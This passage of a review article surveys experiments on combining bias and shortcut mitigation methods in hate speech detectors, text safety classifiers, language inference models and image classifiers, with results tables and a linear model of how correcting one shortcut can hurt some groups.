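| Embeddings + swap | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Swap + fine-tuning | 0.862 | 0.768 | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
| **α-GRU**, baseline | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
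| Embeddings | 0.885 | 0.656 | 0.291 | 0.330 |
| Swap | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.756 | 0.310 | 0.212 |
| Embeddings + swap | 0.877 | 0.689 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Swap + fine-tuning | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| All three | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) reports that Park's team got the largest fairness improvements by combining all three methods. The table only partly supports this. Combining all three gave the smallest gaps on the CNN and the α-GRU, although on the CNN the FPED was only 0.001 lower than with two methods. On the GRU, debiased embeddings plus the gender swap did clearly better than all three. That pair also had the smallest gaps in the whole table, and Park's team named it the most effective.

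But the pair still classified the constructed sentences poorly. Its AUC was 0.667, so an abusive sentence scored higher than a harmless one only about two times out of three. The α-GRU with all three methods had slightly larger gaps, of 5.5 and 3.0 points, but a much higher AUC of 0.912. It would probably be the better choice for someone who wants these sentences classified accurately as well as equal treatment.

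A poor classifier can easily have small gaps. Before trying any mitigation, Park and colleagues trained a GRU without pretrained embeddings. Its gaps were about half those of the GRU baseline above, but its AUC on the constructed sentences was 0.536, barely better than guessing.

Each added method lowered AUC on the original test by about as much as it did alone, whereas its effect on the gaps depended on which other methods the researchers had applied. On the α-GRU, the three methods alone lowered AUC by 0.005, 0.011 and 0.016, which adds up to 0.032, and together they lowered it by 0.035. The sums are also close for the other two networks. The original test tweets have the same gender imbalance as the training tweets, so some of the drop may come from the classifiers relying less on gender as a shortcut.

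Debiased embeddings are the clearest example of a method whose benefit depends on another. They increased the FPED on all three networks when used alone, but reduced both gaps on all three after the gender swap. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) offer a possible explanation in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, which covers a different task, predicting people's occupations. They found that standard debiasing can make the final classifier more biased by giving it a clearer signal of gender. This signal does little harm if gender no longer predicts the label, which the swap is meant to ensure.

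Fine-tuning, by contrast, substantially raised AUC on the constructed sentences for both GRUs, but adding it to the gender swap more than doubled both gaps on the plain GRU. Part of the rise in AUC may come from a mismatch between tasks. The constructed sentences use general insults such as "disgusting" and "idiotic", which are abusive but not necessarily sexist, so a model first trained on general abuse has an advantage. Classifiers trained only on the larger dataset, with the same standard embeddings, had an AUC of at least 0.997 on these sentences, higher than any combination in the table.

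The experiment leaves out one possible pair of methods, embeddings with fine-tuning. Each gender has only 576 test sentences, of which perhaps half are harmless, so differences of a point or less between combinations mean little.

### More data and counterexamples for nine datasets

In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Yang combined two kinds of intervention on BERT, a widely used language model that developers can adapt for classification.

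The first intervention, the multi-task one, is meant to weaken associations that BERT learned from its original training text. In one version, BERT is trained to fill in missing words in hateful sentences before it is trained as a classifier. In the other, it is trained on nine hate speech datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each.

The second, data-specific intervention, targets shortcuts in the dataset itself:

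1. Search for words and grammatical patterns that are unusually common in hateful examples. Most of the words name groups. The patterns can be as ordinary as "Trump is".
2. For patterns, check whether they affect a model trained on this dataset more than models trained on the others.
3. Ask GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing the identity words, and to rewrite hateful sentences without the patterns.
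4. Keep the new sentences that most of a set of existing classifiers consider harmless, and add them to the training data.

The next table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. The challenge set is a separate test meant to differ from the training data.

| Training | Average over nine datasets | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3 | – |
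| Missing-word practice | 74.6 | – |
| All nine datasets at once | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| All nine + masking suspicious words | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| All nine + deleting suspicious words | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| All nine + data-specific intervention | 86.4 | 88.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on all nine datasets. This gives the model far more examples, so the higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean the model is less biased.

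The 2.5-point gain from the data-specific intervention comes mainly from one dataset, ETHOS, where F1 rose from 76.4 to 90.8. ETHOS had only 598 training examples, and the intervention added 873. On the other eight datasets, the average gain was about 1 point. Hiding random stretches of text during training also raised F1 on ETHOS, to 88.9, so variety in the training data may have mattered more for this dataset than counterexamples did.

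The challenge set is also weaker evidence than it appears. It has only 150 sentences, so the 6-point gain is about nine sentences. GPT-3 wrote the harmless half and also the sentences that the intervention added to the training data, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-3's style.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the data-specific intervention without the nine-dataset training, so it is unclear from their results whether the two reinforce each other. They also did not report error rates by group, but they did hide the identity words in four harmless sentences that the baseline had wrongly flagged and the new model had not. Hiding the words changed the baseline's estimated probability of hate by 0.76 on average, and the new model's by 0.04. This suggests that the new model relied less on those words, but the researchers had picked sentences that it classified correctly.

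### Correcting finished safety classifiers

Companies also use classifiers to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) at Google describe a method for developers who cannot retrain these classifiers. They fed the scores of three existing classifiers into a small random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and applied two mitigation methods to the forest's training data.

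The first was counterfactual balancing. For each text that mentioned a group, a language model wrote versions about other groups in the same category, such as other religions, and the new versions kept the original label. The second was a form of reweighing, based on the mistakes of a forest that the team had already trained without mitigation. For harmless texts, let L_i be the average score that this first forest gave to texts about group i. For harmful ones, L_i is 1 minus the average score. The share of extra training examples about group i is then

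$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta L_j}}$$

In a made-up example, harmless texts about two groups have average scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The first group gets 57% of the extra harmless examples when β = 1 and 95% when β = 10. Another setting, λ, determines how much the extra examples count in training.

The main fairness measure was the variance of the scores across versions of the same text, which would be zero if the group made no difference. This variance fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. The measure of overall performance was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most of the harmful text with few false alarms. On the original test set, this area fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On a test set with counterfactual versions, it rose by about 14% for hate and by 11% or 13% for violence (the team gives both figures). Some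 gain on this second test set was likely because the training data had the same kind of balance, as with reweighing on the balanced tweets.

The change also lowered the score for a question about how to advise someone coming out as gay from 0.50 to 0.02, and raised the score for a request to write a threatening letter to Latinos from 0.11 to 0.94.

Sturman and colleagues did not test balancing and reweighing separately, so most of the gain could have come from either. When they varied the reweighing settings one at a time, raising β from 1 to 500 reduced the largest gap in average scores for harmful texts about sexual orientation from 0.122 to 0.070, which suggests that reweighing contributed something. The results were also very sensitive to λ. The variance for safe texts fell by 30% when λ was 1 but rose by about 2,000% when it was 0.01.

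### Relabelling compared with debiasing

All of these methods leave the original labels unchanged. But people who label tweets often mark harmless African American English as offensive, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to deal with this, using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and a dataset of 86,000 tweets. One method, debiased training, discourages the model from relying on dialect by pairing it with a second model that uses only dialect. Two others, AFLite and DataMaps, remove examples that are too easy for a model, on the theory that easy examples often contain shortcuts.

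The alternative was to change the labels. GPT-3 rewrote tweets in African American English as white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect they associate with white users. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, the researchers relabeled the tweet as harmless. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in African American English.

One test measured how often each model wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English, and another measured how often it flagged tweets by people who had reported their own race.

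| Training | F1 | Harmless African American English flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged | All tweets by Black authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased training | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Changed labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

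Changing the labels did best on both tests. It reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Debiased training reduced it to 5.1, slightly worse than the 5.0 from training on a random third of the tweets. The slightly lower F1 for the changed labels is hard to interpret, since the test labels are biased too.

The comparison by author avoids biased labels, but it assumes that Black and white people are equally likely to write toxic tweets. The relabelling was also rough. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. They advise against using automatic translation this way in practice and recommend recruiting labellers who speak the dialect.

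Their experiments also show that a method for reducing one shortcut can make another worse. Training a model not to rely on swear words lowered the share of harmless tweets with swearing that it wrongly flagged from 65% to 44%. But the share for harmless tweets with neutral identity words rose from 10% to 14%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. A developer who addressed swear words first would then have more identity-word errors to correct.

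Zhou and colleagues tested each method separately, so their results don't show whether changing labels and debiased training work well together. In theory they might, because they correct different faults.

### What happens to the other groups

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, combined methods for reducing dialect bias. They reposted the report in January 2025, but the experiments date from 2020. They classified tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. To reduce the influence of dialect, they trained the classifier against an adversary trained to predict a tweet's dialect.

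At first, their training data had equal numbers of tweets in African American and white-aligned English, but more of the African American English tweets were labelled "abusive". The adversary barely changed the gaps. They then selected tweets so that both dialects had the same mix of labels. Balancing the labels alone left the gaps about as large as before, but the adversary now narrowed some of them. For example, the gap in how often the classifier recognised normal tweets fell from 20 percentage points to 13.5 with one version of the adversary and 15 with another.

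This is one of the few cases where two methods seem to depend on each other. As long as dialect predicts the labels, information about dialect helps a model predict them, so the adversary and the classifier probably had conflicting objectives until the researchers balanced the data.

However, overall accuracy fell from 80.1% with the first training set to 77.7% after balancing, and to 77.0% or 74.9% with an adversary. With the first adversary, the share of tweets wrongly labelled hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4% in African American English and from 2.3% to 5.8% in white-aligned English. The gap between the two dialects in the share of tweets labelled abusive also widened, from 7 points to 10. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the categories into abusive and not abusive, the combination no longer helped.

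Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, looked at such costs more systematically. They tested single methods rather than combinations, on three sets of real tweets, and used dialect to estimate whether each author was African American, Hispanic, Asian or white. A method succeeded only if it met all of these conditions:

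- The gap in false positive rates between the worse-off and better-off groups fell by at least 4%.
- The false positive rate did not rise for either set of groups or overall.
- No F1 score fell by more than 5%.

They ran four existing methods that add or remove training examples, 23 times in all. Sixteen runs narrowed the gap enough, but only one met the other conditions. On one dataset, a method called SMOTE narrowed the gap by 43% but raised the false positive rate for the better-off groups from 2% to about 51%.

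Shrestha and Srinivasan's own method adds altered copies of harmless tweets that the filter wrongly flagged. A program replaces words at random until another classifier changes its decision, and the copy is added to the training data labeled as harmless. With a small neural network, all 12 runs met the conditions, though the gap fell by only 6% to 14%. The method was less reliable with larger models. With the largest version of BERT, about 60% of the runs succeeded. Shrestha and Srinivasan did not test large generative models such as GPT-4, which they expect to need very different methods.

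### Which methods fit together

Fillies and colleagues reviewed 83 publications and sorted the methods into four groups by what they change.

| Group | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text-oriented | The wording of the training examples | Masking identity words, gender swap, machine-written examples |
| Sample-oriented | Which examples count, how much, and with what label | Resampling, reweighing, relabelling |
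| Model-oriented | The training procedure or the predictions | Fairness penalties, adversaries, ensembles, changed predictions |
| Meta-information-oriented | The information available to the developer or the model | Explanation tools, additional datasets |

Their example of a conflict involves two text-oriented methods. A developer adds a gender-swapped copy of "She is kind" and then replaces every gendered word with the same neutral token. The original and the copy are now identical, so the second method has undone the first. Every gendered sentence also appears twice in the training data, which gives it extra weight for no reason.

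They suggest combining a gender swap with reweighing as an example of compatible methods, because reweighing doesn't change the text. The two don't interfere, but reweighing may be redundant. If the developer swaps every gendered sentence, each label has equal numbers of male and female examples, and Kamiran and Calders's formula gives every example a weight of 1. Reweighing would then help only with another attribute, such as race. Keeping weights calculated before the swap would create a new imbalance.

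Fillies and colleagues did not test any of these combinations. They illustrate the taxonomy with the experiment by Park's team but mistakenly list adversarial training as one of its three methods instead of debiased embeddings. Park's results suggest that the groups are a weak guide to which methods will work together. Gender swap is text-oriented and fine-tuning from a larger dataset brings in outside information, so the taxonomy gives no reason to expect a conflict. Yet adding fine-tuning to gender swap raised the GRU's FPED from 0.040 to 0.095.

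## Classifiers that rely on several shortcuts at once

When Zhou and colleagues trained a toxicity filter to ignore swear words, it made more mistakes on harmless tweets with identity words. Other researchers have studied such side effects more closely, mostly using shortcuts unrelated to social groups, such as the words two sentences share or the background of a photograph. Their results don't show how a mitigation method would affect women or Black defendants. But a researcher who pastes cars onto backgrounds can control exactly how often each pairing occurs and test the classifier on every combination of shortcuts, including ones that are almost absent from the training data. That makes it easier to see how one correction changes the effect of another.

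### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or neither. In the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, the second sentence usually follows if all its words appear in the first, and words such as "nobody" suggest a contradiction. A classifier that reads only the second sentence can do much better than guessing.

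HANS is a test set for the first of these shortcuts. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) gives examples of its sentence pairs. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't mean that the doctor paid the actor, and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't mean that the artist slept. Every pair has this kind of overlap, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, and it scored 84.6% on the ordinary test set but only 61.1% on HANS.

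### How product of experts works

Product of experts pairs the main model with a deliberately weak one that sees only the shortcut, such as the share of words two sentences have in common. The developer trains the weak model first, then trains the main model on their combined prediction:

$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here p is the main model's probability for each answer and b is the weak model's. The formula multiplies the two and rescales the products so they add up to 1. Training changes only the main model, and the developer discards the weak one afterwards.

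In a made-up example with two possible answers, 100 sentence pairs have complete word overlap and 90 of them are entailments. The weak model therefore gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The main model starts at 0.5, so the probability used in training is p′ = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. With the usual loss, each example pushes the main model's entailment score up or down by the difference between the right answer (1 or 0) and p′.

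| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Push up from each of the 90 entailments | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Push down from each of the 10 others | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 45 − 5 = 40 up | 9 − 9 = 0 |

In ordinary training, the main model quickly learns to predict entailment from overlap. With product of experts, the training updates for and against that prediction cancel, so the model can only improve by finding another feature that distinguishes the 90 pairs from the 10.

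In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) derived the formula from Bayes' rule. The formula is correct if all answers are equally common and if, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the example. To break the second assumption, they added to each MNLI pair a marker that usually gave away the answer and a flag that showed when the marker was random. When the flag was on, the model gave the answer suggested by the marker an average probability of 22.5%, below the neutral 33%. It had learned to cancel out the weak model's mistakes, so it was biased against the marker once the weak model was removed.

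Their fix, learned-mixin, multiplies log b by a weight that the main model calculates for each example. This brought the figure to 34.5%. The problem could easily arise when a dataset has several shortcuts, because one may indicate when another is unreliable.

### Keeping accuracy on ordinary data

In experiments by Utama and colleagues, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered it on the ordinary MNLI test by 1.6 points. Most of the loss was on examples the weak model could solve, because the main model had learned little from them. Adding the weak model back at test time restored the lost accuracy, but also the poor performance on HANS.

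Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps all the examples but makes the targets less certain. An ordinary model, the teacher, first assigns probabilities to the answers for each training example. If β is the weak model's probability for the correct answer, each of the teacher's probabilities is raised to the power 1 − β and rescaled:

$$S_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

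A new model then learns to reproduce these softened probabilities. If the teacher gives one of two possible answers a probability of 95%, the new model's target for that answer is 95% when β is 0, 81% when β is 0.5 and 57% when β is 0.9. The new model still learns the right answer from easy examples, but with less confidence.

This method scored 69.1% on HANS and 84.7% on the ordinary test, so it matched product of experts on the first without losing accuracy on the second. It combines two techniques, which Utama and colleagues also tested separately. Training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities gave 64.4% on HANS, and ordinary training with less weight on easy examples gave 65.3%. The two gains add up to 7.5 points, close to the full method's 8.0.

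Confidence regularization worked less well when nearly all the training data contained the shortcut. In a dataset of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the examples. Utama and colleagues also tested the models on PAWS, a set of question pairs with scrambled words.

| Method | Quora, same meaning | Quora, different | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different |
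|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularization lost less accuracy on pairs with the same meaning, but it still misclassified four out of five scrambled pairs with different meanings. With so few counterexamples, both methods mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

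### Adding product of experts to cleaned data

Utama and colleagues trained a separate model for each shortcut and left the removal of several at once to future work. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) tried to remove several shortcuts from the training data. These included single words, pairs of words, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a model given only the second sentence of each pair.

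For each feature and label, they calculated how far the label's share among examples with that feature is from one third, measured in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}/n}}$$

If a word appears in 300 pairs and half of them are contradictions, its z-statistic is about 6.1, far too high to be due to chance. The researchers used GPT-2 to write new sentence pairs and rejected any that contained one of the features most strongly associated with the pair's label. They updated the list of features as the dataset grew.

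They then trained BERT with product of experts on the cleaned data. For SNLI, they used a strict version that also leaves out suspicious pairs from the original dataset. For MNLI, they kept all the original pairs and added the filtered new ones. The "hard" test sets contain only examples that a model reading just the second sentence gets wrong.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
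|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.45 | 80.34 | 84.11 | 75.88 | 54.36 |
| Cleaned data | 88.08 | 82.82 | 85.12 | 78.60 | 62.57 |
| Product of experts | 90.25 | 82.92 | 84.69 | 77.54 | 63.40 |
| Both | 87.65 | 84.48 | 85.38 | 80.03 | 68.75 |

(The last three columns are for models trained on MNLI. The baseline is lower on HANS than in the earlier experiment, although both used BERT, because HANS scores vary a great deal between training runs.)

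On the hard tests and HANS, the combination did better than either method alone, and its gain was 80% to 95% of the sum of the two separate gains. Neither method alone had come close to removing the shortcuts, so combining them still helped, although methods with overlapping targets are often redundant. On SNLI-hard, the model still scored about 5 points below its ordinary test score with the cleaned data alone, and about 7 points below with the other method alone.

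On the ordinary SNLI test, the combination was less accurate than either part alone and 2.8 points below the baseline. On HANS, the model trained on the strict version of the cleaned MNLI data without product of experts averaged 67.69%, only about a point below the combination. That difference could be chance, because the 67.69% average had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over five runs and the product-of-experts results are from single runs. Wu and colleagues did not try product of experts with the strict MNLI data.

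More data may also explain some of the improvement, since the cleaned MNLI dataset had 744,326 pairs instead of 382,702. The benefit was smaller for better models. Averaged over five tests, cleaned data raised accuracy by 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base but 1.2 for the larger RoBERTa-large, which scored 75.7% on HANS without any mitigation.

### Shortcuts that remain inside the model

A model can stop using a shortcut in its answers and still represent it internally. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect shortcuts from BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair. One probe predicted whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. They used a compression score to measure how easily the probe could do this. The score is higher when the probe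 needs less information to learn the task.

The score for how easily the shortcut could be detected was 1.9 for BERT before training on language inference and 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI. With product of experts, confidence regularization and similar methods, it rose to between 3.6 and 4.9. The shortcut also tended to be easier to detect in models that improved more on the difficult test sets. This correlation was positive for six of the seven pairings of shortcut and dataset (0.29 to 0.76) but negative for negative words on MNLI (−0.26). Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two methods made word overlap harder to detect.

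A more direct test applied one method at four strengths, and the shortcut became easier to detect as the strength increased. This may be because a model has to recognise the shortcut to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that easier detection isn't necessarily harmful. It could still matter when methods are combined, because many of the methods applied second retrain only the model's final layer. If the data for that step still contain the shortcut, the new layer can easily relearn it.

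### Two shortcuts in one photograph

The clearest evidence that correcting one shortcut can make another more harmful comes from image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds. The classifier has to decide whether a car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

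Each shortcut matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to the supplement to the published version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), there are 8,000 training images, so only 20 have no matching shortcut. The test set has 500 images, with all the combinations equally common.

Li and colleagues tested methods that use labels for the background, the object or both. Group DRO gives more weight in training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Domain-independent training uses a separate output for each type of background or object. In the table, the "usual mix" column weights the test results to match the training data. The other columns show accuracy when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong type of car.

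| Method and labels used | Usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Domain-independent, background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Domain-independent, object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
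| Domain-independent, both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Whenever a method used labels for only one shortcut, accuracy fell on images where the other shortcut was wrong. With object labels, for example, domain-independent training lowered accuracy on images with the wrong background from 82.3% to 58.1%. A developer who tested only for the labelled shortcut would have seen almost complete success. Each figure in the last three columns comes from about 125 images, so a difference of a point or two means little, but these drops in accuracy are far larger.

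Using both labels prevented this shift but lowered accuracy on the usual mix by 6 to 9 points. A third method, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, lowered it to 71.1%. This drop is unsurprising because only about 80 training images would be left. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that penalties against shortcuts can also suppress features that actually determine the label.

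Methods that try to find shortcuts without labels had the same problem. JTT, for example, trains a model briefly, then trains a final model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Which shortcut it corrected depended on how long the first stage lasted. When that stage lasted one pass through the data, the final model did better than the baseline on images with the wrong background and worse on images with the wrong object. When it lasted two passes, the reverse was true. The first model had learned the background first. After one pass, its predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time, and after two passes both figures were about 71%.

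### An ensemble with one layer per correction

Li and colleagues' own solution, the last-layer ensemble, applies a different image edit for each shortcut. One edit swaps the background and another swaps the object. If all the edited images go into one training set, the edits can interfere with each other. In a second experiment, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, models had learned to associate watermarks with cartons because many training images of cartons had a watermark. An edit meant to stop models relying on texture also made watermarks stand out more and strengthened that association.

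The ensemble gives each kind of edit its own final layer on top of a shared network. Another layer estimates which kind of edit an image shows and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was above 90% in all four columns, and accuracy on the usual mix fell by less than a percentage point.

Li and colleagues also tested the ImageNet version without some of its parts. They measured how much adding a watermark to photographs of cartons raised accuracy on them. A smaller gain is better, since a watermark shouldn't help. The gain was 30 points for the baseline and 10 for the full ensemble. With all the edits but only one final layer, it was 18 points. With several final layers that always counted equally, it was 36, worse than the baseline. So the benefit depended on choosing the right layer for each image rather than averaging the corrected models.

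The drawback is that a developer has to know every shortcut and be able to edit it. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) argue that this requires steps such as cutting objects out of photographs, which may be impractical for many datasets. Their method, *BAdd*, uses labels for the shortcuts instead. During training, it adds features that describe the background and the object to the main network's features just before the final layer. The shortcuts already explain the easy images, so the network learns mainly from the others, much as in product of experts. Afterwards the developer removes the added features and retrains the final layer.

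On UrbanCars, BAdd's accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the usual mix of images and images with both shortcuts wrong, compared with 5.9 points for the last-layer ensemble. But BAdd was less accurate in both cases, scoring 91.0% against the ensemble's 96.7% on the usual mix, and 87.1% against 90.8% with both shortcuts wrong. It was also less accurate when only one shortcut was wrong, so a developer who compared only the drops in accuracy would have chosen the less accurate model for every kind of image.

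Sarridis and colleagues also tested BAdd on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the classifier predicts whether a person is a man or a woman. The shortcuts are lipstick and heavy makeup, which almost no men in the data wear. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.1% on people who don't fit the lipstick pattern, and from 86.7% to 92.7% on those who don't fit the makeup pattern. On balanced test sets, it rose by 1.3 points for lipstick and 2.3 points for makeup. The best competing method improved each of these four figures by half a point or less.

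Correcting both attributes together improved both results, with no sign of the shift seen on UrbanCars. This case is easier, though, because people who wear heavy makeup usually wear lipstick too, so correcting for one is likely to help with the other.

### Why correcting one shortcut can harm a group

Li and colleagues left the theory to future work. In November 2026, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offered an explanation based on a simple linear model. Every shortcut has a strength s, and so does the core, the feature that should determine the answer. For images where the core points to the right answer, the classifier is correct if this sum is positive:

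$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{right}} s_j - \sum_{\text{wrong}} s_j$$

The two sums cover the shortcuts that the classifier still uses, one for those that point to the right answer and one for those that point to the wrong answer. In a made-up example, the core has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2.

| Shortcut removed | Both right | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
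|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Object | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At first the classifier correctly labels images with the wrong background only because the object compensates. Removing the object shortcut makes it get those images wrong. Removing the background shortcut instead makes every group correct, because the core is stronger than the object. Alavi proved that under this model, removing another shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, although it can harm other groups. The smallest sufficient set of corrections removes the strongest shortcuts first and stops when the core outweighs everything left.

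This suggests another explanation for the wider gaps on UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues described as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. In one version of Alavi's model, the classifier gives the remaining shortcut the same weight as before, and the gap widens only because the other shortcut no longer offsets it. The accuracies on UrbanCars fit this explanation, since every method that used labels for one shortcut did better than the baseline when both shortcuts were wrong. They don't rule out increased reliance, however, because some of the methods also change how much each training image counts.

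The same arithmetic could apply to people. If a hiring model wrongly favours both men and younger applicants, the two errors partly cancel for a well-qualified older man. If a developer corrects only the sex bias, the model may reject some of these men it would previously have accepted, even though it has become less biased overall.

### Tests of the theory

Alavi tested the predictions on bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The corrections were exact edits that swapped the background, or added or removed the watermark.

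| Shortcut removed | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Applying either correction alone lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on images where the other shortcut was wrong, and accuracy on the worst group was highest with both corrections. The losses were smaller than on UrbanCars, probably because the network was already good at recognising the birds.

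In a harder test with pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border. The baseline scored 99.2% on ordinary test data and 0% on the worst group. Correcting all four shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.9%. Before all four were corrected, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly corrected shortcut had matched the right answer and an uncorrected one had not.

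Groups in which all the misleading shortcuts had already been corrected were predicted not to change, but they lost 8.5 points. The core feature was unreliable in some of these pictures, and the remaining shortcuts had been leading the classifier to the right answer.

The theory also gives a new reason to combine corrections, because they can compensate for each other's flaws. Developers increasingly use generative models to edit training images, and some edits will accidentally change the bird as well as the background. In Alavi's tests, 5% bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was corrected. When both shortcuts were corrected, accuracy was still 85.9% with 10% bad edits. Removing a penalty for giving different answers before and after an edit raised that to 96.9%. The penalty is useful when the edits are right, but when an edit has replaced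 the bird, it trains the model to ignore the bird.

### Finding shortcuts without labels

Much of the work since 2025 has been on removing the need for labels. Alavi's method, PEEL, looks for edits that change the model's output more than irrelevant edits do. A small sample of these edits is checked, and the model is retrained on those that pass. A second version proposes the edits itself by comparing images the model gets wrong with ones it gets right.

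On UrbanCars, the worst group's accuracy was 20.0% for the baseline, 80.5% for group DRO with labels and 94.1% for either version of PEEL with exact edits. With edits from an image generator, it was only 72.0%, ranging from 65% to 77% across runs. On CelebA, generated edits did slightly worse than no mitigation. The system usually identified the right shortcuts, but on the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method by other researchers that needs no shortcut labels, reached 88.5% on UrbanCars in the same comparison. It was no better than the baseline on another dataset with misleading backgrounds, so its success may not carry over to other datasets. Comparisons on image data also depend on how carefully researchers tune the baselines.

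Using every available correction sometimes worked better than selecting among them. In a language inference experiment by Alavi, training on all 12 ways of rewriting sentences gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 59.0% for the baseline and about 62% to 63% for methods that selected some of the 12. When the rewrites are unlikely to change the right answer, a developer may do better to use them all than to search for the ones that matter.

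*VB-Mitigator* (2025), a shared framework for testing mitigation methods on images, reports that many existing methods struggle when a dataset has several biases. *MiMu* (2025) found that when a strong and a weak shortcut were both present, performance could fall between the levels seen with each alone. It suggests that the weak shortcut may draw the model away from the strong one, but says that the interaction is still poorly understood. In Alavi's model the shortcuts' strengths add up, which may not hold for every network.

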